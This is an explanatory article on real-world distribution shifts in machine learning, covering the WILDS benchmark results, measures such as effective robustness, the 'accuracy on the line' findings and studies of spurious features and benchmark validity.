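# Real-world distribution shifts where large-scale pretraining helped little: WILDS and related evidence

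## What is a real-world distribution shift, and how is robustness to it measured?

A machine learning model learns a task from examples, and its developers usually test it on more examples from the same source. Once the model is in use, the data often come from somewhere else, such as another hospital, another country or a later year. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data in use a *distribution shift*, and accuracy under a shift is often much lower than in the developers' own tests. *Pretraining*, a round of training on a very large general dataset before the task itself, has a mixed record of reducing this problem in real deployments. Many people expected it to help because, around 2021, some pretrained models held up far better than earlier models on several variants of ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs in image recognition. People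 disagree about the record since then partly because they measure different things.

In one example, a research team trains a neural network to detect tumors in slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at three Dutch hospitals. Pathologists have outlined the tumors, and the team cuts the slides into small square patches, half with tumor at the center and half without. The network correctly classifies 93.2% of unseen patches from those three hospitals but 70.3% of patches from another Dutch hospital, where random guessing would get 50%. The task is the same in both cases. The main difference is probably the stain, because laboratories dye tissue before putting it under the microscope and the results look different from one laboratory to the next.

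*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reported the figures for Camelyon17, one of ten datasets in its benchmark of shifts from actual applications. Data from the same distribution as the task's own training data are *in-distribution* (ID), and data from a shifted distribution, here the new hospital, are *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

### Domains and how they shift

Koh and colleagues describe all ten datasets with one piece of notation. Every example has an input x (a tissue patch), a label y (tumor or no tumor) and a *domain* d, which identifies the source (the hospital). Each domain has its own fixed distribution P_d. The training data and the test data are both mixtures of domains, with different weights q:

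P_train = Σ_d q_train(d) · P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_test(d) · P_d

The training and test distributions then differ only in their domain weights. In *domain generalization*, the test domains all have zero weight in training. The tumor detector is an example, since its training data included no slides from the test hospital. The usual aim is a low average error on the new domains. In a *subpopulation shift*, the test domains all appear in training, but in different proportions, and the usual aim is a low error on the model's worst domain. In CivilComments, a WILDS dataset, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the domains are the demographic groups that the comments mention. A classifier can do well on average there and still flag harmless comments because they contain the word "Black" or "gay".

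Some real applications involve both domain generalization and subpopulation shift. One example is FMoW, a dataset of satellite images labeled by land use. Its training images are from before 2013 and its test images are from 2016 onward, so it tests domain generalization over time. It also involves a subpopulation shift, because all five world regions appear in both periods but in unequal numbers, and Koh and colleagues score a model by its accuracy in the region where it does worst.

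The notation doesn't specify how the domains differ, but the kind of difference strongly affects what pretraining could fix. Two camera traps differ in lighting, angle and vegetation, but also in which animals walk past. In poverty mapping, where a model estimates household wealth from satellite images, even the meaning of a visual cue could change between countries. Koh and colleagues give the example of metal roofs, which indicate more wealth than thatch roofs in Kenya and Uganda but might indicate less elsewhere. In a country where they do indicate less, a model trained in Kenya and Uganda would misestimate wealth even if it recognized metal roofs very well.

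### What makes a shift "real-world"

Much of the research on robustness measures how far accuracy falls when researchers add noise, blur or artificial fog to test images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call these shifts synthetic, and call shifts natural when the test images are unmodified. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

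Natural shifts in this sense are not necessarily ones that deployed systems face. ImageNetV2 is a second test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Both are good scientific tools, but nobody needs their images classified for practical work. Koh and colleagues wanted shifts that people in some field already had to cope with. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. A gain on ImageNet variants is therefore fairly weak evidence of a gain on camera-trap or tumor images, which has to be tested directly.

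The WILDS team chose the ten datasets with specialists in each field, using three criteria. The shift had to cause a large drop in performance for standard models. The split and the metric had to reflect a real use. The problem also had to offer some "leverage", meaning training data from several domains, labelled by domain, so that a learner had a chance of finding what the domains have in common.

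The table gives Koh and colleagues' baseline results, all from models trained with *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the ordinary method of minimizing the average loss over the training set. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Dataset and task | Domain | Metric | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species in photos | camera trap | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17: tumor in tissue patches | hospital | accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
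| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | experimental batch | accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: biological activity of molecules | molecular scaffold | average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in field images | place, time and sensor | accuracy, averaged over sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | group mentioned | worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
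| FMoW: land use from satellite | year and region | worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap: household wealth from satellite | country, urban or rural | correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon: stars from review text | reviewer | accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150: code completion | code repository | accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

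The F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each species, so a rare cat counts as much as the common turkey. Koh and colleagues chose it because rare species are the ones ecologists most need to track. Measured by plain accuracy, the iWildCam drop is much smaller, from 75.7% to 71.6%. Because the metrics differ from row to row, the gaps can't be used to rank the datasets by difficulty.

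Several of these baselines were already pretrained. The models for iWildCam, RxRx1, GlobalWheat and FMoW started from ImageNet weights. The text models for CivilComments and Amazon started from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and the Py150 model started from one pretrained on code. The Camelyon17 network is the only one that Koh and colleagues explicitly describe as *trained from scratch*, meaning from random initial weights on the task's own data. They mention no pretraining for the molecule and poverty models. So on most of the image datasets the baseline already includes some pretraining, and the remaining question is what larger or broader pretraining adds.

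### Which in-distribution score?

The OOD column is straightforward. The ID column hides a choice, and the choice can double the gap or halve it.

The usual way to measure in-distribution performance is to train on the training domains and test on held-out data from those same domains, which Koh and colleagues call *train-to-train*. One model can provide both this score and the score on the shifted data, but the two scores come from different test sets, and one set may be harder. In their wheat example, the training images come from Europe and the test images from North America and Australia. If wheat grows more densely in the test regions, the heads overlap more and any detector will miss more of them, even one trained on local images. Some of the drop in performance would then be due to harder images rather than the shift.

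The cleaner alternative is *mixed-to-test*. Here the researchers swap some data from the test domains into the training set, keep its size about the same, and evaluate on the remaining test data. Now both scores refer to the same kind of images, and the only difference is whether the model had seen that kind before. Five of the datasets have results for both procedures:

| Dataset | Gap, train-to-train | Gap, mixed-to-test |
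|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| GlobalWheat | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| FMoW | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | 0.12 | 0.15 |

On wheat, the correction removes close to half of the apparent drop in performance. On the cell images it makes the drop larger, because the usual ID test set happened to contain more of a cell type that is hard to classify. The Camelyon17 figure is probably too low, since only one of the test hospital's ten slides could be used for training. Even that one slide raised accuracy at the hospital from 71.0% to 82.9%.

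For iWildCam and Py150, the published gap is train-to-train, meaning that the ID score comes from held-out data in the training domains. Koh and colleagues defend this choice because hundreds of cameras and thousands of repositories were randomly split between training and test, so neither set should be harder than the other. For CivilComments and Amazon, the "ID" score is the overall average, and the "OOD" score is the result for the worst group or for a reviewer whose reviews the model classifies poorly. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some of these gaps may reflect noisier labels or less informative reviews.

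Tuning also changes the gap. The team chose hyperparameters and stopping points using a validation set from another shifted domain. When they tuned the Camelyon17 model on ID data instead, ID accuracy rose to 98.7% and OOD accuracy fell to 65.8%, a gap of 32.9 points with the same data and architecture. Anyone comparing a pretrained model's gap with a published baseline gap should first check that both were measured and tuned in the same way. According to the WILDS website, version 2.0 added unlabeled data to eight datasets but did not change the labeled data or the metrics, so older results remain comparable.

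### The shifts that did no harm

WILDS includes only shifts that cause a large drop in performance, so it can't show how common such drops are. The team also reports shifts that caused little or no drop. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, a model that lists the objects in an image showed no substantial drop across users, weather, times or locations. A slide presentation by the same team, *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* (David, Kundaje and colleagues), adds that the day-to-night shift there caused no substantial drop "if training set is sufficiently diverse". Many of the shifts the team tried on Amazon and Yelp reviews, such as those across time, reduced accuracy only modestly.

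A dataset of police stops in New York fails the test in a different way. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one, and performance differed sharply by race. But when Koh and colleagues trained a model only on stops of Black pedestrians, its precision for that group was 0.131, compared with 0.135 for a model trained on the same number of stops of all groups. More representative training data did not help, so distribution shift did not explain the disparity. They suspect the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

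WILDS included a dataset only if standard models showed a performance drop under its shift, and most of those models were pretrained on ImageNet, text or code. If ordinary pretraining had already removed the drop on a dataset, that dataset would have been excluded. WILDS therefore probably leans toward shifts that a moderate amount of pretraining leaves unsolved, and poor results on these ten datasets should not be read as a measure of how well pretraining works on average wherever models are deployed.

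### Training algorithms that mostly failed

Before turning to more data, researchers tried to make better use of the domain labels. Koh and colleagues tested three well-known methods for doing this. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features for which the best linear classifier differs between domains. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss on the domain where it is highest, instead of the average loss.

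On nine of the ten datasets, Group DRO, IRM and CORAL did not clearly beat ordinary training (ERM). On images from the new hospital, accuracy was 70.3% with ERM, 68.4% with Group DRO, 64.2% with IRM and 59.5% with CORAL. On the camera-trap images, CORAL had a slightly higher macro F1 than ERM (32.8 against 31.0), while IRM scored only 15.1. On FMoW, results ranged from 30.0% to 32.3% across the methods.

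CivilComments is the exception to the claim "No improvements over ERM!" on David and colleagues' slide. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 56.0% to 70.0%. A simpler method, showing the model toxic and harmless comments equally often, reached 69.2%, so the gain seems to come mostly from rebalancing the data. Even 70.0% is still far below the average accuracy of 92.2%.

Koh and colleagues remained hopeful about these methods, since most had been designed for other settings and WILDS offers many more training domains than older benchmarks. But since the methods had helped so little with the existing data, the obvious next step was to try different data.

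### Pretraining, and what CLIP seemed to promise

Taori and colleagues had similarly found that, of the many interventions they compared, only training on larger and more diverse datasets improved robustness on several natural shifts, and the effect was small. A model trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 percentage points higher than expected on shifted test sets. Another, trained on 300 million images from a Google-internal collection, scored 0.23 points lower than expected.

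There are several ways to put a pretrained model to use, and they can give quite different results under a shift:

- *Fine-tuning* continues the training on the task's own data and adjusts the pretrained weights, usually all of them.
- A *linear probe* leaves the pretrained weights alone. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and only a simple linear classifier on top of those features learns from the task's data.
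- *Zero-shot* use involves no training on the task's data at all.

Pretraining data also varies widely in amount and kind. ImageNet pretraining uses about 1.3 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. *Web-scale* pretraining uses hundreds of millions of examples or more, collected from the web with little manual selection. People often call a large model pretrained this way and meant to be adapted to many tasks a *foundation model*.

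CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, raised expectations that large-scale pretraining would improve robustness. It learned to match 400 million web images with their accompanying text. To classify a photo zero-shot, a user writes each candidate label as a short caption, such as "a photo of a zebra", and CLIP picks the caption whose representation is closest to that of the image. Used this way, it roughly matched the ImageNet accuracy of a standard network trained on ImageNet, and it scored far higher than that network on sketches, artistic renditions and ObjectNet. Earlier models had gained a point or two from extra data, while CLIP removed a large part of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to these other test sets.

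Excitement about CLIP's results was reasonable, but so was caution. The standard network had trained on ImageNet, so the variants were shifted data for it. CLIP had trained on neither, so its comparison was never quite between familiar and shifted data. The variants also show everyday objects, which are common on the web, unlike the stained lymph nodes and fluorescence microscopy images of cells in WILDS. A user of a WILDS dataset would also normally fine-tune CLIP, which gives up the zero-shot condition. From the start, WILDS has had a main leaderboard that favors the standard models without external data and a separate one for submissions with extra pretraining.

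### Accuracy, gap and effective robustness

If pretraining improves a model's performance at the new hospital, whether the model counts as more robust depends on which of the three common measures we use.

*OOD (out-of-distribution) accuracy* is a model's accuracy on shifted data. A hospital using the model cares about this number, but a model can score high either because it copes with the shift or because it is more accurate on all data.

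The *ID-OOD gap* is a model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy minus its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that drops from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14, although the second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data. A model can also have a small gap because it is inaccurate on both distributions. On the RxRx1 cell images, ordinary training gave 35.9% ID and 29.9% OOD accuracy, a gap of 6.0 points. IRM's gap was only 1.7 points, but its accuracy was 9.9% ID and 8.2% OOD.

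*Effective robustness*, which Taori and colleagues proposed, asks whether a model does better on shifted data than its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. It needs a baseline. One takes many ordinary models, plots OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, and fits a curve β that gives the typical OOD accuracy for each level of ID accuracy. Then

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

A model on the curve has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is. For many shifts, the models fall close to a straight line once the axes are rescaled. Taori and colleagues used a logit scale, and a common alternative is the *probit scale*, which passes each accuracy through the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Both stretch the region near 100%, where each additional percentage point is harder to gain.

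An invented example shows how the yardsticks come apart. Say that ordinary models on some task follow the line

probit(OOD) = 0.7 · probit(ID) − 0.2.

For a model with 80% ID accuracy, probit(0.80) is 0.842. Multiplying by 0.7 and subtracting 0.2 gives 0.389, and converting back gives a predicted OOD accuracy of 65.1%. For 90% ID the same steps run from 1.282 to 0.697 to 75.7%. Now compare an ordinary model at the 80% mark with three pretrained ones:

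| Model (invented) | ID | OOD | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.0 | 65.1 | 14.9 | 0 |
| Pretrained A | 90.0 | 75.7 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Pretrained B | 90.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 | +4.3 |
| Pretrained C | 80.0 | 70.0 | 10.0 | +4.9 |

Model A improves on both the original and the shifted data, and its 10.6-point gain on the shifted data could mean many more correct diagnoses in a clinic. But its effective robustness is zero, because an ordinary model that reached 90% on the original data another way, such as through a better architecture, would have done equally well under the shift. Most people would want Model B even though Model C has the highest effective robustness, because C is less accurate than A on the shifted data.

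The gap between ID and OOD accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, even for models on this line. At 95% ID accuracy, the predicted OOD accuracy is 82.9%, so the gap shrinks from 14.9 to 12.1 points with no gain in robustness.

The claim that "pretraining helped little" can therefore be true by one measure and false by another. If the claim is about usefulness, it should be judged by OOD accuracy. If it is about whether web-scale data make models less sensitive to a change of hospital or country, it should be judged by effective robustness, though Taori and colleagues advise against looking at that number alone. They found that models made robust to tiny malicious changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a video test set, but their accuracy on the shifted frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of network without this protection.

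Effective robustness also depends on which models the baseline is fitted to. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard ImageNet models, and they warn that on other shifts the baseline may follow another trend or depend on the architecture. A baseline fitted to models trained from scratch can be used to measure what any pretraining adds, while one fitted to ImageNet-pretrained models can be used to measure what pretraining on web data adds beyond that. Results can also vary widely between training runs. On Camelyon17, the OOD accuracy of the same training recipe has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across random seeds, so a 4-point advantage from a single run could easily be luck.

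## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data?

Effective robustness only makes sense if ordinary models with the same ID accuracy also have similar OOD accuracy, and older theory gave little reason to expect that. It offered bounds of the form

|acc_D − acc_D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where D is the training distribution, D′ is the shifted one and d is some measure of the distance between them. If the two are far apart, a model with 90% accuracy on D could have nearly any accuracy on D′ without violating the bound. Two models that tie on D could end up very far from each other on D′.

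*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found empirically that, on many shifts, a model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy almost exactly.

### The scatter plots

The team trained over 3,000 models, which differed in architecture, training settings, random seed and amount of training data. Most were neural networks, but others included nearest-neighbor classifiers, random forests and logistic regression on raw pixels. The team tested each model on held-out ID data and on shifted data, then plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, both on the probit scale, with one point per model.

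On most of the shifts, the points lay close to a straight line instead of forming the cloud expected if OOD accuracy varied freely. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a newer test set modeled on it.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
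|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same photos with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, ImageNet-pretrained models | new camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

A shift can lower accuracy even when R² is high. The lines don't follow the diagonal on which ID and OOD accuracy would be equal, and on shifts like ImageNetV2 all the models lose a predictable amount of accuracy.

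The weakest fit in the table is for iWildCam models trained from scratch, partly because of measurement problems. Many species have ten or fewer photos in the test set, so each model's macro F1 is quite uncertain. The labels are also noisy because they come from whole video clips, so an empty frame can be labeled with an animal that walked through a moment earlier. Miller and colleagues used an automatic animal detector to drop doubtful frames from the evaluation, but this improved the fit only slightly.

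The team also tried to move models off the line by varying model size and regularization on CIFAR-10, testing networks after every pass through the training data, and training on random subsets with as little as 1% of the images. These changes all moved models up or down the same line, and the same happened on FMoW. So a larger training set of the same kind improves accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, but doesn't raise shifted accuracy above what the line predicts. If web-scale pretraining does, it must be because web data are different, since more data alone isn't enough.

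Training on different data changed the relationship between the two accuracies in some cases but not others. ImageNet's classes cover those of CIFAR-10, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet models on both CIFAR test sets without training them on CIFAR-10. These models followed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two sets but still below it. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the newer images being harder for current models (people do about equally well on both sets). After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models returned to the ordinary line. Fine-tuned ImageNet models also followed the ordinary line on FMoW, but they followed a different one on iWildCam.

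### Where the line breaks down

On Camelyon17, the tumor dataset, in-distribution (ID) accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital do not follow a precise linear relationship (R² = 0.40). Among models trained from scratch with about 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%.

Miller and colleagues tried several ways to tighten the relationship:

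| Camelyon17 models | R² for single runs | R² after averaging ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best score on ID data | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best score on another shifted hospital | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Trained with random color changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over ten random seeds made no difference for models trained from scratch, so random variation in training isn't the whole explanation. ImageNet pretraining did not help either, and the spread in OOD accuracy stayed very large. R² alone can mislead here because it falls when all the models have similar ID accuracy, even if the scatter in OOD accuracy is unchanged. The most effective change was to randomly vary the colors of the training images to imitate differences in staining between hospitals. This raised average OOD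 accuracy and narrowed the spread, but large fluctuations between single runs remained. These models all had fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unknown whether the tight fit would extend to weaker ones.

The test set may also contribute to the scatter on Camelyon17. It has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides at one hospital, and patches from one slide look alike. If a model does poorly on the stain in one slide, it probably gets thousands of patches wrong together. Miller and colleagues simulated this with a simpler task, telling cats from airplanes in CIFAR photos. They built a test set of 10,000 images by making altered copies of a few originals. With one or two originals per class the linear fit was very poor, and with more originals R² improved from 0.66 to 0.94. Building the *training* set from a few originals weakened the fit much less, with an R² of 0.89 from as few as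 two per class. Repetitive test images are therefore a plausible cause of the scatter, though the experiment used other data and can't confirm it.

Near-duplicates also weakened the linear trend between ID and OOD scores on iWildCam. Camera traps take photos in bursts, and the first version of the dataset randomly assigned photos from the training cameras to the training set or the ID test set. Photos from a single burst, often of the same animal in the same place, could therefore end up in both. With this split the correlation was far weaker, and the fine-tuned models formed a nearly vertical band, with similarly high ID scores but widely different OOD scores. This was probably because the ID test partly measured memorization. The current version splits the photos by date, which removes the shared bursts, though some near-duplicates remain, mostly empty frames from the same camera at a similar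 time of day. The two experiments also differed in image resolution and training settings, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. Whether a shift appears to show a linear trend can therefore depend on how researchers build the ID test set.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Why would there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which one appears. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Examples of class y are points in d dimensions that scatter around the center y·μ with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes the center and the spread:

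μ′ = α·μ + β·Δ and σ′ = γ·σ.

Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers, and Δ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The probit of the accuracy is therefore the distance from the class center to the decision boundary, counted in standard deviations. Substituting the shifted center and spread gives

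probit(OOD) = (α/γ) · probit(ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. Only the second term can move a classifier off that line, and it depends on how far θ happens to point along Δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so this term is usually tiny. Theorem 1 makes this precise. If θ is independent of Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

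|probit(OOD) − (α/γ) · probit(ID)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

The deviation shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension.

An ID accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by a slope of 0.7 gives 1.151, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with this slope, 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032. With those settings, the theorem guarantees, with 95% probability, an OOD accuracy between about 84.5% and 90%. With only 1,000 dimensions, the same shift would widen that range to between 42% and 99%. Nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests also fell on the line in the simulation, although the theorem only covers linear classifiers.

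The shift determines the slope. Someone who trains only on D has no information about Δ, so they can't deliberately choose a classifier that stays accurate under it. A better training method raises accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, much as in the real scatter plots.

### Three ways to break the model

The theorem assumes that the shift is independent of the classifier, but an adversary who knows θ can point Δ directly against it. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues replaced the random Δ of length 1 with an adversarial one of length 0.03. By the formula above, this lowers the targeted classifier's OOD probit by 0.47, which would reduce an OOD accuracy of 87.5% to about 75%. In practice, the accuracy of image classifiers under deliberate attack does not follow the line either.

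A change in covariance can also break the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data, even with no adversary. Suppose the noise is much weaker in some directions than in others. A classifier that relies on the low-noise directions does well in distribution, but those directions lose their advantage if the shift adds the same amount of noise everywhere. In the simulation, ten of 500 dimensions had low noise, and the shift multiplied their variance by 26, compared with 1.25 for the other 490. Classifiers with stronger regularization, which limits the size of the weights, held up better. In a test on real photos, R² was 0.44 when plain random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

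Pretraining data can also move classifiers above the line. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. These examples carried information about Δ, so the classifiers were no longer independent of it and rose above the line, becoming more accurate OOD and less accurate ID. In this model, extra data improve effective robustness only if they contain information about the particular shift, and adding more data from D does not move the line. If real tasks work similarly, web-scale pretraining should help most where web data contain the kind of variation involved in the shift.

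This is a toy model, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that it can't predict which real datasets will show a linear trend between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. For instance, it doesn't explain why the trend is almost perfectly linear when the shift is fog added to CIFAR-10 images.

### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

In principle, a line could also slope downward. If cows stand on grass in the training photos and on sand in the new ones, a model that relies on the background becomes more accurate on the familiar photos and less accurate on the new ones. The background is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Wenzel and colleagues had fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models on many datasets and reported that they never saw such a trade-off. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on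 Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that it does occur and that earlier studies missed it because of how they chose their models.

Their main experiment used Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on it with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data and with ten further seeds. This gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. To cover a wider range of behavior, they also trained classifiers together in sets of 24, with a penalty on classifiers that relied on the same features.

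Among ordinary classifiers built on the same network, those trained longer usually had slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were so small that Teney and colleagues had to zoom in on some of the plots to see the pattern. It was obvious among the deliberately varied classifiers, whose OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. When the team plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the trade-off disappeared and the points formed a vertical band like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The team also tested five more datasets, using ordinary training methods and recording results after every pass, and found inverse correlations of varying strength on four.

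Teney and colleagues' findings conflict less with those of Miller and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Miller and colleagues had already reported Camelyon17 as their main exception, and on CIFAR-10 and FMoW they had tested networks throughout training and found them on the line at every stage. Teney and colleagues do not claim that inverse correlations are common, and they say the frequency is hard to estimate. They establish that researchers cannot assume a positive correlation on a new dataset without checking. They also rightly warn that many researchers choose among models by ID accuracy, which discards the models that do best under the shift wherever there is a trade-off.

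They also doubt that more data alone would remove the problem. If cows mostly appear on grass in a dataset, they will still mostly appear on grass in a sample ten times larger from the same source.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one way to turn a rising line into a falling one. They used a version of FMoW with an artificial link between region and label, and they added label noise with a probability of 0.5. They then fine-tuned over 400 ImageNet-pretrained models and tested them on the original WILDS test set:

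- When models had fitted all the noisy training labels perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy.
- Without label noise, the correlation was positive, even though the artificial link was still there.
- With label noise but without a perfect fit, for example because training stopped early, the correlation was positive but weaker.

A simpler experiment on colored handwritten digits gave a similar result, with a positive correlation at low noise and a negative one at high noise.

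The mechanism is roughly that a model has to memorize wrong labels, and it does so with features that have nothing to do with the task. These do little harm until a shift changes them. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the shift turns a positive prediction negative with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n · (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

Here n is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it puts on them, γ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, C is the classifier's highest score on any example before the shift, and σ describes the randomness of the shift. γ and σ have different meanings in Theorem 1. With the other quantities fixed and n large enough for the conditions to hold, Γ grows with n and an error becomes nearly certain. More training data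 can make this worse because, at the same noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In the paper's linear simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

That level of noise is extreme, and Sanyal and colleagues added it to the data themselves, along with the link between region and label. On the unmodified FMoW data, the linear fit is one of the tightest in the table above. Their result is therefore better evidence of how the linear relationship can fail than of how often it does.

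### Do benchmarks with a line test the right thing?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks show a clean upward line between ID and OOD accuracy because their shifts leave spurious features predictive. If cows also stand on grass in the new photos, for example, a model that only recognizes grass still classifies them correctly. On this argument, the line doesn't show that relying on spurious features is harmless. If a shift made those features misleading enough, models that exploit them should do well ID and badly OOD, which would break the line.

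An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that for a test to be useful, the non-causal correlations with the label must either reverse in the shifted data or become much weaker relative to the noise. The 2025 paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derives conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and proves that a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy should not appear when they hold. Salaudeen and colleagues found such a correlation on most of the leading benchmarks and concluded that those benchmarks are poor tests of methods for removing spurious features. For new benchmarks, the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt old correlations.

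In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun compared benchmarks built to test for spurious features. They found that the benchmarks disagree substantially, so the best methods on one do poorly on another.

How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is for. A shift that leaves spurious features intact is little help in testing whether a method removes them. FMoW is still a fair test of its own shift for someone who wants to classify next year's satellite images, whatever features the model uses, but it gives no assurance about a different shift that reverses a correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen making a similar point about scale. He objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment, and says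 that some critical situations need more robustness to spurious correlations.

Average accuracy can also hide a failure within one test set. Suppose a new model has higher ID accuracy than an old one. On half of the shifted photos, the new model is 90% accurate and the old one 70%. On the other half, the new model is 50% accurate and the old one 60%. Overall OOD accuracy is 70% for the new model and 65% for the old one, so a line through the two models on a plot of OOD against ID accuracy slopes upward, even though the new model does worse on half of the photos.

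In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks with a gradient-based method called OODSelect. They found subsets of the shifted data, sometimes more than half of it, on which higher in-distribution accuracy went with *lower* out-of-distribution accuracy. One example is Terra Incognita, a camera-trap dataset, with three camera locations for training and a fourth for testing. Daylight is a possible spurious feature in this dataset, and the overall accuracy hides its effect.

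A search for images on which better models do worse will probably find some by chance alone, so the strength of the finding depends on how large and meaningful the subsets are. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their subsets are semantically coherent, and *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* reports that they are not simply the hardest images, on which ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation near zero. If these results hold up, a pretrained model could be on or above the line overall and still fail more often than its predecessor on a particular kind of image, such as one type of night-time photo.

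### Effective robustness without a line

Miller and colleagues point out that even when the linear fit is close, making a classifier worse can raise its effective robustness. Suppose a classifier in the two-class model with slope 0.7 has 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy. Replacing a random half of its answers with coin flips lowers these accuracies to 72.5% and 68.75%. The line predicts 66.2% OOD accuracy for a model with 72.5% ID accuracy, so the altered classifier has an effective robustness of +2.5 points, even though it is much less accurate than the original on both distributions.

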